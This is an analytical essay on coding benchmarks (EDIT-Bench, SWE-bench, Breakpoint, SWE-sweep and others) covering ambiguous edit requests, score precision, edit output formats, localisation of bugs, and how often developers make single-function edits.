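Some of the requests in EDIT-Bench are hard to understand without the code. One user wrote "do not use R style, use python style". Another pasted in only an error message about a running event loop. The shortest request is the single word "remove". The file defines a graph, and its functions for removing a vertex and removing an edge are both wrong. Because the user had highlighted nothing, the designers conclude that the request was to correct those two functions, not to delete code. That is a sensible reading, but a colleague who received the same message would probably have asked what it meant. The benchmark doesn't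 allow questions, and a model fails if it interprets the request differently from the person who wrote the tests.

Highlighting narrows down the code a request could refer to, since the median highlight covers 138 tokens in files of typically about 4,500. The designers tested seven strong models with the code and request alone, then added the highlighted section, and then the cursor position.

| Model | Code only | With highlight | With highlight and cursor |
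|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.4% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 54.6% | 56.5% | 58.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 53.0% | 56.5% | 44.8% |
| o3-mini | 60.0% | 56.3% | 55.2% |

The highlight raised the scores of five of the seven models, by at most 3.5 points, and lowered the other two. Adding the cursor position helped some models but lowered GLM-4.6's score by nearly 12 points. Most of these differences are small. Claude Sonnet 4's gain is 13 of the 540 problems, and it could come from just three original problems, each counted in most of its translations.

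When the designers supplied a highlight, they also told the model to change only that section. They left this instruction out of prompts without a highlight. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of knowing where to look, because the restriction could hurt results if the right edit needs a new import at the top of the file.

### What the models found hard

Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on EDIT-Bench, the 2025 paper's benchmark, at 64.8%, and was the only one of 40 models above 60%. Models did best at fixing bugs, averaging 52%, against 45% for optimisation and 40% for adding features. An error message often points to the faulty line and shows what the fix must achieve, whereas a request for a new feature leaves more unspecified. GPT-5, though a strong reasoning model, scored lower than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and the benchmark's designers found that it failed on indentation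 and edge cases. EDIT-Bench scores correlate only weakly with scores on other coding benchmarks.

EDIT-Bench counts a problem as hard if no more than 20 of the 40 models solved it. The hard problems had instructions nearly five times shorter than the rest, and slightly longer highlights. The CanItEdit experiment supports the idea that short requests cause failure to some extent. The five-fold difference in EDIT-Bench is weaker evidence than it sounds, because instruction lengths vary enormously, with a mean of 238 characters and a standard deviation of 738. A few long pasted error messages among the easy problems could account for much of it. CanItEdit varied the instruction and kept the problem fixed, so its 8.7-point difference is a better estimate of the effect of extra detail, at least for the models of that time.

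### Three sets of numbers, and newer models

The number of problems in *EDIT-Bench* differs between versions. The 2025 paper mentions 109 core problems, but its total of 540 is five times 108, and the leaderboard also lists 108 core problems. The version at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, has 545 problems, which is five times 109. Three models score above 60% in that version, compared with one in the 2025 paper.

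The extra problem can explain only part of that change. On the leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solves 323 of 540 problems, or 59.8%. If it also solved all five versions of the added problem, it would have 328 of 545, or 60.2%. On the same assumption, the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would reach only 59.6%. Something else must have changed, perhaps some of the tests or the choice of models. Five models are above 60% on the leaderboard's core problems alone, so the number of models above that mark depends a good deal on which problems are counted.

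| Model | Core (108) | Complete (540) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| o3-mini | 63.0% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.2% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5 | 51.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The newest models on the leaderboard date from autumn 2025, so 65% is not a good guide to what the leading models of late 2026 can do with these requests.

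GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025, does better in a system that tests its edits and lets it correct them. Tarshish and colleagues used the model in three roles: one instance planned the edit, another made it, and a third ran the tests and reported what had failed. The system solved 51.2% of 445 tasks on its first attempts and 68.6% after up to three rounds of correction. The feedback came from the same tests that decided the score, and a developer's tool would have such tests only if somebody had already written them for the change.

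Tarshish and colleagues compare their system's 68.6% with Claude Sonnet 4's 64.8%, but the two systems were tested on different sets of tasks. They had removed 40 tasks with faulty or unstable tests. If Claude Sonnet 4 had failed all of those, its 350 successes would be 70% of the remaining 500. They had also removed 55 tasks in which the highlight and cursor added nothing to the code, because they judged that these needed no real edit. It seems more likely that the user had not highlighted anything, as with the request "remove". If so, the filter removed some of the vaguest requests.

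### How precise is a score on 109 problems?

If the designers had happened to collect 109 other requests, the scores would have been different. For n independent problems and a success rate p, the standard error (the typical size of this chance variation) is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 65% with n = 109, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 109), or about 0.046. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 9 percentage points, in each direction, so the score is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 74%.

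Putting 545 into the formula would shrink the margin to 4 points, but it would treat each translation as a new problem. A model that can't fix a piece of code when the request is in English will usually fail in Polish too. Statisticians allow for such copies with an effective sample size:

effective n = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the total number of tasks, m is the number of copies of each problem, and ρ measures how closely the results on copies agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results. With N = 545, m = 5 and ρ = 1, the effective number is 109 again. Even with ρ = 0.8 it is only 130, and the margin is still 8 points. (Agreement isn't perfect for every model. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scores almost 14 points lower on the complete set than on the core, so the translations do measure something, namely how well a model copes with other languages.)

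*Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) found that the core problems come from only 86 distinct pieces of code, so they aren't fully independent either. Using 86 instead of 109 gives a margin of error of 10 points. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 970 new problems.

Comparisons between two models are more precise than this suggests, because both attempt the same problems and only those that one solves and the other fails affect the difference. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 72 core problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 65. Suppose Sonnet 4 solved 14 problems that Sonnet 4.5 failed, and failed 7 that Sonnet 4.5 solved. The difference is 7 problems, with a standard error of about √(14 + 7), or 4.6, so the 95% interval runs from −2 to 16. In that case, the older model's lead could be due to chance. If the two models disagreed on fewer problems, the same lead would be more convincing.

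The results by category are less certain. Bug fixes make up 22% of the problems, or about 24, and a single model's score on 24 problems has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Averaging over 40 models reduces the effect of any one model's peculiarities, but all 40 attempted the same 24 bug fixes. The finding that fixing bugs is easier than adding features is plausible, but a different sample of requests could have narrowed or even reversed the gap.

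### How the edit gets into the file

The format of a model's edit also affects its score. In both CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench, the model outputs all the code, including the parts that don't change. When the highlighted code is 138 tokens of a 4,500-token file, about 97% of the output is copied.

Many tools use something shorter. In search and replace, the model quotes the old lines and then gives the new ones:

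```
SEARCH
    if number or not text:
        raise ValueError(text)
REPLACE
    if number or not text:
        raise ValueError("Bad duration: " + text)
```

The quoted text has to match exactly one place. In the corrected duration parser, the line `raise ValueError(text)` occurs twice, so if a model quoted only that line, the tool could not determine which one to change. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested 97 edits built directly from correct answers, and 11 failed because the quoted text matched several places. A unified diff, the format that version-control software uses, avoids the problem by giving line numbers, but the model has to get those numbers right.

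Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, provide the cleanest evidence on the format itself. They took one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and trained separate copies on the same edits written in different formats. These are the results on CanItEdit:

| Format | What the model writes | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole code | Everything, changed or not | 53.2% |
| Function rewrite | Each changed function, old and new | 50.3% |
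| Matched text | The changed lines with at least three lines around them | 47.2% |
| Unified diff | Line numbers, with three lines of context | 17.3% |
| Minimal unified diff | Line numbers, without context | 7.6% |

The same model with the same training examples can score 53% or 8%, depending on the edit format. Numbering the input lines helped, but the two unified formats still reached only 31% and 24%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models have trouble with exact positions, and that disconnected fragments differ from the complete code they learned from. Consistent with this, rewriting whole functions did as well as rewriting all the code, averaged over five benchmarks (57.3% against 57.1%), and it took fewer tokens for longer inputs. Stronger models may depend less on the format. With a model twice the size, the gap between whole code and matched text on CanItEdit fell from 6 points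 to about 3.

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *No One-Size-Fits-All*, got a very different ranking with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. From SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from Python projects, they selected 500 tasks in which the developer's fix changed only one file. The model received the issue description and the whole file. They compared three strategies: rewriting the code in a single step, search and replace, and plan then apply, in which a large model drafts the change with placeholders for the unchanged parts and a smaller model fills them in.

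| Strategy | Tasks solved | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite in one step | 12.6% | 3,539 tokens |
| Search and replace | 48.2% | 1,268 tokens |
| Plan, then apply | 22.4% | 941 tokens |

The 36-point gap can't be attributed to the format alone, because Wan and colleagues represented each of the three strategies with an existing system, and these systems also differed in other ways. The search-and-replace system could look up relevant code within the file and retry when a patch failed, and the third system relied on a second, weaker model.

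File length probably explains much of the disagreement with Cheng and colleagues. A model copying a long source file has many more chances to drop or alter something than one copying 43 lines. Wan and colleagues found that rewriting worked better on shorter files and was the only strategy to solve 17 of the 500 tasks. Together, the three strategies solved 322 tasks (64%), so a tool that always picked the right one for each task would do much better than any single strategy. Wan and colleagues trained a small model to choose the strategy, which raised the success rate on a second set of 650 tasks from 38.3% with search and replace to 46.6%.

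Every model had to write out each EDIT-Bench file in full, and most of these files are far longer than CanItEdit's. Some of the failures, possibly including GPT-5's trouble with indentation, may be copying errors that a different output format would have avoided. EDIT-Bench didn't test other formats, so nobody knows how many points each model lost this way or whether the losses changed the ranking.

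## Issue resolution and the search for the place to edit

In issue resolution, a model gets a whole repository and an issue, which is a bug report or feature request filed on a site such as GitHub. It has to find the code that needs changing and edit it. With an instructed edit, by contrast, the developer has usually opened the right file already and may have highlighted the right lines.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for these tests. Its creators collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 2,294 that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests and had at least one fail-to-pass test, meaning one that fails before the fix and passes after it. The model receives the issue, which averages 195 words, and the code as it was before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files. It solves the task if its changes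 make the fail-to-pass tests pass and don't break the tests that already passed.

Claude 2, the best of the early models, solved 1.96% of the issues. The repositories were too large for it to read, so a keyword search chose the files, and in almost half the tasks the search found none of the files that the developer had changed. When Jimenez and colleagues supplied those files, Claude 2 solved 4.8%. When they cut the files to the changed lines plus 15 lines on either side, it solved 5.9%. Finding the place to edit mattered in 2023, but Claude 2 still failed on more than 90% of the issues when shown where to edit.

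### A complaint about downloads

The request to make the duration parser accept several units could have reached the project like this:

> Our server is slow, so I set the time limit to 1m30s. Downloads still fail after half a minute. If I write 90s, it works.

The user doesn't mention a function and hasn't seen an error message. The network client passes "1m30s" to `parse_duration`, gets a ValueError and silently falls back to 30 seconds. The correct edit from the first section would resolve the complaint, but a model has more to do before it can make that edit:

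- **Understanding the report.** The last sentence is the best clue. The same length of time works when the user writes it differently, so the problem is in how the program reads the setting.
- **Localisation.** A search for "time limit" leads to the network client, which does what its author intended. The model has to follow the call from there to the parser.
- **Deciding the extent of the change.** The model could raise the default to 90 seconds, teach only the network client to read "1m30s", or extend the parser for all its callers. The first would satisfy this user and leave the fault in place.
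- **Coordinating several places.** Suppose the project also has a settings screen that rejects anything except one number and one letter. The model then has to change that check too, and the two functions have to agree on what counts as a duration.

A designer who tells the model to edit `parse_duration` has already done most of this work.

### How many issues need only one function

Issue resolution overlaps with function-level editing, because many issues need only a small change. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-bench Multimodal*, found that 83% of the reference solutions in SWE-bench edit one file and 65% edit one function. About two-thirds of the tasks are therefore function-level edits in which the model isn't told where to edit. The mean across all solutions is 3.0 functions, so the other 35% must edit about 6.7 functions on average.

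SWE-bench Multimodal contains 619 tasks from JavaScript projects, each with an image in the issue or the tests. Only 40% of its solutions edit one file, and 32.5% edit one function. These shares are low partly because of how people build web pages. In 28% of the tasks, the developer changed more than one type of file, such as a script and its style sheet. The share of solutions that edit a single function therefore depends a good deal on the kind of software.

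People who report bugs often name the function that isn't working, so the issue partly reveals where to edit. Bellam (2026), in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, measured this by showing models an issue without the repository and asking which functions to change. On issues that were newer than the models, Qwen3-32B included all the right functions in its first ten guesses 21% of the time, compared with 33% when it could search the code. Because the models couldn't have memorized these issues, Bellam attributes the 21% mostly to issues that name the function to change.

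Shi, Yang and Chen (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, read through 40 runs in which agents repaired real bugs without help. In 30 of them, the agent began by searching for a name that appeared in the bug report or the failing test. In seven it went straight to a file that the input pointed to, and in three it guessed the name of a class from the name of its test. The agents revised their first guess in 13 runs. But none of them had to start from only a symptom, as in the complaint about downloads.

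### Breakpoint

Real issues differ in wording, size and subject as well as in how well they point to the code, so it is hard to isolate how much difficulty the search adds. In the Breakpoint benchmark, Hariharan and colleagues avoid some of this variation by damaging working code themselves. They made 930 tasks from 30 Python repositories, each with at least 1,000 GitHub stars and a test suite that passed and ran in under a minute. In every task, the damage caused at least five tests to fail.

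In remove mode, the model knows which function has lost its body, but in discovery mode it knows only which tests fail and has to find a subtle fault. Another model, o4-mini, wrote the faults. It was told to make each one hard to find and then hard to fix, and it could check its attempts against the tests. In the duration parser, for example, it might replace `total +=` with `total =`. "90s" and "7d" would still work, but "1h30m" would come out as 1,800 seconds because the minutes overwrite the hour. The solving model has to repair the damaged function itself, and a workaround elsewhere counts as a failure even if all the tests pass.

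Success ranged from 55% on the easier single-function tasks to 0% on the hardest. In discovery mode, each model solved between 59% and 92% of the tasks in which it found the faulty function. Their overall success rates were much lower, so the search was a large part of the difficulty. The models that did less reasoning also had trouble after finding the right place.

This is one of the better comparisons available, but it probably overstates how much having to search for the fault reduces repairs. A fault that is easy to find may also be easy to fix. Shi and colleagues found this pattern in a set of Java bugs, using a separate tool that guesses where each bug is. GPT-5.6 Luna, working without the tool, repaired 79% of the bugs for which the tool's first guess was right and 63% of those the tool missed entirely. If Breakpoint's models had been told where every fault was, they would probably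 have repaired fewer of the faults they hadn't found themselves than one would expect from the 59% to 92%.

Besides whether the location is given, the two modes differ in how much code has to be written. A deleted function has to be written from scratch, while a planted fault may need only one changed line. The benchmark's designers tried four tasks in each mode and solved all eight, in 4 to 30 minutes each. They found single hidden faults generally easier than deleted functions, even though they had to locate the faults first. A cleaner experiment would present the same fault twice, once with the faulty function named and once without.

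### Length and centrality

Hariharan and colleagues also wanted to know what makes a deleted function hard to restore. They measured its length in lines of code and its harmonic centrality, which describes how closely the rest of the project is connected to it:

H(f) = sum over all other functions f′ of 1 / dist(f′, f)

Here dist(f′, f) is the number of calls on the shortest path from f′ to f, and a function with no path to f adds nothing. The scheduler, the backup cleaner and the network client each call the duration parser directly, so each adds 1 and the parser scores 3. If a nightly job calls the backup cleaner, the job is two calls from the parser and adds 1/2, which raises the score to 3.5.

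The paper's appendix instead defines the measure by the paths that lead out of a function. The parser would then score 0, because it calls nothing else in the project. It is therefore unclear whether the reported effect concerns functions that many others rely on or functions that rely on many others.

The effect comes from a logistic regression, which models the odds of success, p / (1 − p). One standard deviation more code lines cuts the odds by about 55%, and one standard deviation more centrality cuts them by about 20%. For a task that a model would otherwise solve half the time, this gives:

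| Change in the function | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 50% |
| One standard deviation more centrality | 0.80 | 44% |
| One standard deviation more lines | 0.45 | 31% |
| One more of each | 0.36 | 26% |
| Two standard deviations more lines | 0.20 | 17% |

A regression on length alone has a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit, where 0 means no better than guessing the average) of 0.216, and adding centrality raises it only to 0.221. Hariharan and colleagues treat length as a sign of local difficulty and centrality as a sign of difficulty with the whole system. Both effects are statistically significant, but this regression gives little reason to think that centrality matters much once you know the length. In discovery mode, neither measure clearly predicted which tasks were hard.

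Their other experiments support the distinction better. When o4-mini was allowed 32 tool calls and eight submissions, rather than eight tool calls and two submissions, the tasks it solved shifted towards more central functions, and much less towards longer ones. The tasks solved by GPT-4o and by o4-mini, a reasoning model, differed in function length but not detectably in centrality. This fits the finding that longer reasoning helped with puzzles, while reading more code helped with project functions.

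### Several faults at once

The hardest discovery tasks have faults in several functions that are at most four calls apart. The success rate of o4-mini fell steeply as the number of faults rose, and it solved none of the tasks with four faults.

Some of that fall would occur even if the faults were independent, because a model that repairs each fault with a probability of 0.55 would repair all four only 0.55⁴, or 9%, of the time. The drop to zero suggests that related faults make each other harder to diagnose, perhaps because a test can keep failing after the model has repaired one of its causes. But the result comes from a single model, and the drop from 9% to 0% that independence leaves unexplained is much smaller than the full drop from 55%.

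Those models date from early 2025, and the strongest models now can handle many more bugs, at least when someone has described them. For *SWE-sweep*, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 4,068 real bugs from 100 repositories and set each repository back to a moment when many of its bugs existed at once. In one experiment with 684 bugs in 20 repositories, they gave the model all the issue texts for a repository together, so each run had an average of 34 bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 75% of the bugs.

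The bugs in SWE-sweep have separate reports and are mostly far apart in the code, so this doesn't show that Sol would solve Breakpoint's four-fault tasks. Smaller models also still struggle to fix many bugs in one run. GPT-5.6 Luna fixed 44% of the bugs when given all the issue texts and the exact line ranges in one run, and 83% when given a separate run for each bug.

### Finding the place in 2026

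Current models almost always find the fault in a short program. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) planted 610 single-line faults in solutions to algorithmic puzzles. Three recent models found 98.2% to 99.9% of them by reading the problem description and the code, without running anything. But the programs were typically 8 to 19 lines long and came with a precise statement of what they should do.

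In whole repositories, the best evidence comes from telling agents the correct place to edit and measuring how much it helps. Shi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks checked by people, and on two other collections. They also rewrote the Verified issues to remove clues about the location. In another condition, they described the bug's cause without saying where or how to repair it.

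| Tasks | No help | True file | True function or class | Cause | True function or class, and cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.4% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 77.8% | 80.0% |
| The same, without location clues | 68.4% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 75.4% | 81.4% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 33.3% | 34.6% | 35.2% | 40.0% | 42.1% |
| Bugs from SWE-Bench Pro | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.8% | 52.9% | 52.9% |

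Giving the models the true location raised their scores by 0.8 to 4.6 percentage points. There wasn't much more to gain, because in 89% to 99% of runs without help, the three models in the study opened a file that the developer had changed. Removing the clues from the issues lowered the score by 5 points, but Luna could usually manage without them. Knowing the cause helped more than knowing the location in three of the four rows. A model wrote the descriptions of the cause after seeing the developer's fix, so some may have hinted at the answer. Each figure comes from one run per task, so a difference of a point or two could easily be chance.

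*FlowPlan* (2026) has similar results for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of larger tasks. In 86% to 90% of sessions, agents opened a function that the developer had changed. The main difficulty was working out the right repair.

Older systems with a fixed sequence of steps gained more from being given the true location. *Beyond Localization* (2026) tested three of them on 300 SWE-bench tasks, and the number solved rose from 84 to 121, from 88 to 129 and from 98 to 117. An agent can notice that it is in the wrong file and look elsewhere, while a fixed pipeline settles on a location earlier. That probably explains why Shi and colleagues found so little benefit from six tools that suggest locations to an agent. Success fell slightly in 17 of the 18 combinations of tool and model. Tools that also explain the fault may do better. *SHERLOC* (2026) adds a diagnosis to each location and reports an average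 gain of 4.4 points.

The search is still hard when the symptom appears far from the cause. On a set of security bugs, the agents in *FlowPlan* opened the right function in only 60% to 65% of sessions. They tended to start where the program had crashed, although the repair often belonged in another function that should have checked the input. *How Should Agents See Code?* (2026) describes a Linux bug in which the kernel froze while copying files to a network drive. The fault was two layers below the file system, in the code for remote calls, and an agent with ordinary search tools hadn't found it after 42 actions. Bugs that involve several communicating programs are another example. *DDBench* (2026) tested six models on such bugs, and their scores ranged from 9.7% to 51.6%, although the same models were within 7 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified.

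Small models have trouble even with ordinary issues. In Bellam's main experiment, which used plain text search, a model with 0.6 billion parameters listed all the right functions in 1% of tasks, compared with 29% for a model with 32 billion. Even when Bellam added the right function to the first search results, the 4-billion-parameter model used it about three-fifths as often as the largest model.

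An agent that doesn't know where to edit can also pass by treating the symptom. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) gave an agent running Gemini 3 Pro the files that kernel developers had changed to fix crashes. With the files, the share of crashes it stopped fell from 75.0% to 69.4%, while the share of patches equivalent to the developers' own rose from 15.3% to 17.2%. The differences are small, but they suggest that some of the unaided patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause.

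### When the model edits a different function

Scores for localisation can also be very low. Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *FeatX*, took 38 changes to features in five Java projects and asked which functions each one would have to modify. If G is the set of functions that the developer changed and M is the set that the model names, then

precision = |M ∩ G| / |M|, recall = |M ∩ G| / |G|

and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

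| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeatX | 41.6% | 35.8% | 0.385 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.7% | 18.4% | 0.270 |
| Cursor's agent | 15.9% | 13.0% | 0.143 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.0% | 9.0% | 0.143 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.0% | 6.0% | 0.100 |

The developers changed 10.6 functions per task on average, so Claude Opus 4.5 found about two of them. The agents in the study by Shi and colleagues nearly always opened one correct file, but that is much easier than listing every function that has to change for a new feature.

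FeatX itself runs on DeepSeek-V3, so a better method can help a model find more of the functions. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the user gives FeatX part of the answer. FeatX first builds a map of the project's features, and when the user edits one of them, the system gets the code already linked to that feature.

A more general problem with these scores is that a feature can often be built in more than one place, but Li, Zou and colleagues counted an existing function as correct only if its name exactly matched one in the developer's commit. Bugs, too, can often be fixed in more than one place. Shi and colleagues looked at cases in which a model had repaired the same SWE-bench Verified bug at least twice under different conditions. The successful repairs changed different lines in 39% of these cases and different files in 12%. In 8% of the Verified tasks, the developer's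 fix didn't change code inside any existing function, so there was no function to match.

Suppose a model resolves the complaint about downloads by changing both `parse_duration` and the settings screen, while the developer changed only the parser. Its recall is 100% and its precision 50%. *XAgent* (2026) uses F1, which combines the two, and criticises earlier systems for accepting any set of edits that includes all the developer's locations. Under that looser rule, a model could rewrite half the project and still get full marks for localisation. But the model may have been right to change the settings screen, so a low F1 doesn't prove that it edited the wrong place. Neither measure can replace running the tests.

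### Issue resolution near the ceiling

By October 2026, the strongest systems had almost no room left to improve on one of the main issue benchmarks. SWE-Bench Pro was designed as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, with projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Its solutions are much less like function-level edits than Verified's. Among the bugs that Shi and colleagues took from it, 83% of the fixes span several files, compared with 14% in Verified.

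For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks and repaired or removed 480 of them, mostly because the tests required something that wasn't in the instructions or because the grading was faulty. Of the remaining 642 tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved all but four (99.4%), Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1% and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9%. The lowest-scoring of the 11 systems, which used Claude Haiku 5.5, solved 87.2%.

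The best models therefore no longer have serious difficulty coordinating changes across several files, provided that the task is clear. The instructions in SWE-Bench Pro are clearer than most bug reports. Unlike a user's complaint about slow downloads, they list requirements as well as the problem, and they describe any new functions or other interfaces that the tests will use, which often reveals part of where to edit. The repairs made the instructions clearer still by adding, in 119 of the revised tasks, a requirement that the tests had checked but the instructions had not stated.

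Dan and colleagues also selected 51 hard tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Scores on these tasks range widely, from 52.9% to 98.0%, as expected given this selection. Even this set doesn't reliably separate the top four systems.

### Does withholding the location still separate strong models?

On ordinary issues, finding the place to edit explains little of the difference between models. The strongest models usually find the right place, and telling a weaker one like Luna where to look raises its score by only a few points. The models differ more when nobody tells them what is wrong.

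In SWE-sweep's normal setting, the agent receives a repository and an instruction to find and fix all the bugs in it. Four of the models also appear in the results for SWE-Bench Pro V2:

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | SWE-sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.4% | 1.5% |

Of these four models, GPT-5.6 Sol comes third on the issue benchmark but is far ahead on SWE-sweep. The two studies mostly used different harnesses, but that doesn't seem to explain Sol's lead over Opus 5. When Lieret and colleagues also ran both models in their makers' own tools on part of the benchmark, Sol still led, though only by 1.6% to 1.1%.

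The low scores look like a failure of localisation, but the experiment on 20 repositories points to something else:

| What the model receives | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Names of the files to change | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Line ranges to change | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| Line ranges, one bug per run | 39.2% | 31.3% |
| Issue texts | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Issue texts and line ranges | 78.1% | 43.8% |
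| Issue texts and line ranges, one bug per run | 87.3% | 82.9% |

The exact lines added only 3 points when Sol already had the issue texts, while the issue text added 48 when Sol had the exact lines and a single bug to fix. The faulty lines alone may not show what someone expected them to do. The original code of the duration parser, for example, has no obvious error. It rejects "1m30s", which seems consistent with its description of durations "such as '90s'", and this counts as a bug only because a user complained about it.

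Lieret and colleagues tried to keep only bugs that a careful reader could recognise from the repository alone, and human reviewers agreed that nearly all of a sample of 50 met this standard. The scores still understate what the agents achieved, because agents get credit only for repairing bugs that somebody had already reported and fixed, not for real faults that nobody had noticed. The known fixes changed only 17% to 28% of the files that the agents changed, and some of the agents' changes to other files may have been useful.

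Function-level tasks give the model both the location of the edit and a description of what the code should do. For strong models in late 2026, the description appears to help far more than the location. A function-level score may therefore be a fair guide to how well such a model handles a clearly written issue, even though the issue doesn't name the function. It is a much weaker guide to whether the model would notice that the function needed changing.

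## How much of developers' work consists of such edits

Developers often change a single function, but estimates of how often vary widely because researchers count different things. In ten JavaScript projects, about half of the bug-fixing commits changed at most one piece of code, but those commits contained no more than 15% of all the pieces changed. The share of work made up of such edits is also changing, since many developers now let AI agents write nearly all of their code. These figures concern Frequency, the premise that single-function edits are a large part of everyday work. The evidence for Likeness, the premise that benchmark tasks resemble those edits, is separate and less favourable.

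### Lines and functions in a commit

Riehle, Kolassa and Salim (2014), in *Developer Belief vs. Reality*, measured 8.7 million commits from open-source projects, using a snapshot from March 2008. The usual comparison tool lists only added and removed lines, so it can't distinguish a rewritten line from a deletion next to an unrelated addition. For a block with a added lines and r removed lines, they took the midpoint between the two extremes:

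size = (max(a, r) + (a + r)) / 2

The most common commit size was 1.5, which is the value for replacing one line, (1 + 2)/2. The correct edit to the duration parser comes to 14 lines, so it is larger than the typical small fix.

The average commit was far bigger, at 466 lines. A few enormous commits raised it above even the 90th percentile, which was 261 lines. The smallest 90% of commits can contribute at most 0.9 × 261, or 235, of the 466 lines in the average, so the largest tenth must contain at least about half of all the changed lines. Most of the changed code may well be in large commits, even though most commits are small.

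Developers' impressions are a poor guide to this. The median guess among 73 survey respondents was 20 lines for the most common size and 50 for the average. They overestimated the first about thirteenfold and underestimated the second about ninefold. Without a count, a benchmark designer's remark that developers often change one function could be just as far off, in either direction.

Three changed lines can be in three different functions, so line counts don't show how many functions a commit edits. *Investigating and Recommending Co-Changed Entities for JavaScript Programs* (Jiang, Zhong and Meng, 2021) counts entities instead. An entity is a function, a class, a variable, or a block of statements outside all of these. The study covers about 15,000 commits from ten popular projects, including Node.js and React. Depending on the project, 41% to 52% of the commits added, deleted or changed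 more than one entity, so about half edited at most one.

That half is only a rough estimate of the share of single-function edits. Some of those commits changed a variable or a loose block of statements and no function at all. On the other hand, a commit that changed one function and added a constant for it counts as a multi-entity edit, although many people would call it a change to one function. Jiang and colleagues also chose commits whose messages contained words such as "bug", "fix" or "error". New features probably involve more functions, as in the *FeatX* study, where the average feature change involved 10.6. (For SWE-bench, which consists of resolved issues, 65% of the reference solutions edit one function.)

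The share falls sharply if one counts edited entities instead of commits. Across the ten projects, developers edited 53,209 entities, and at most 7,903 of them were the only entity edited in their commit. At least 85% of the edits were therefore made alongside others. The largest commit, which added support for a new web protocol to Node.js, changed 335 entities.

Many of these joint edits depend on each other. In one Node.js commit, the developers added a function that checks whether a value is usable as a callback, and changed seven existing functions to call it. They forgot an eighth, `fs.read`, which needed the same change. Each of the seven edits would make an easy function-level task, but the developers' mistake was failing to find every function that needed the change.

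### Commits, pull requests, requests and hours

Suppose a developer spends four hours on the complaint about downloads described in the previous section. Most of that time goes to finding out why "1m30s" doesn't work. They then ask an assistant to extend `parse_duration`, and make a second request to change the settings screen, which rejects such durations. They commit both changes with a new test, add a page of documentation and open a pull request.

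| Unit | What the developer did | Share that is a single-function edit |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the assistant | Two requests, each about one function | 2 of 2 |
| Commit with code changes | One commit with two changed functions and a test | 0 of 1 |
| Pull request | One, with code, test and documentation | 0 of 1 |
| Working time | 20 minutes of editing in four hours | 8% |

For the same afternoon, 100%, 0% and 8% are all correct figures, because each measures something different. Somebody choosing a tool for quick edits needs the share of requests, while a company that wants to know how much labour the tool could save needs the share of working time.

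Working time is also the hardest of the four to measure. The closest evidence comes from Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, who collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers used coding agents on public projects. They sorted the developers' 229,000 prompts by purpose:

| Purpose of the prompt | Share |
|---|---|
| Understanding existing code or behaviour | 18.2% |
| Operations in git, the version-control system | 12.6% |
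| Creating new code | 12.1% |
| Debugging | 12.1% |
| Refactoring, testing and setting up connections | about 13.5% |
| Other | 31.5% |

Creating new code accounts for only about one prompt in eight. Adding debugging and everything in the fifth row raises the total to only about 38%. Some of the "other" prompts are probably also requests for code, because a language model labelled each prompt without seeing the conversation, and a message such as "yes, do that" is ambiguous on its own.

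These shares of prompts can't be converted into hours, because a log of assistant use leaves out meetings, reviews of colleagues' code and anything else that happens outside the session. Baumann and colleagues report a median session time of 5.5 to 10.7 minutes per 100 committed lines, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, but they warn that this omits coding before and after the session. This evidence therefore leaves it uncertain how much of a developer's day goes to writing code. The large share of prompts about understanding code suggests that function-level edits would make up a smaller share of developers' work if it were measured in hours rather than commits.

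### How people use assistants inside the editor

Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur write in their audit of editing benchmarks that instructed edits account for roughly 19% of real-world interactions with coding assistants. They take the number from Cassano and colleagues, who searched a public collection of a million chatbot conversations for blocks of code. Cassano and colleagues found 4,188 conversations with a code-related request, of which 831 (19.8%) included a request to edit code.

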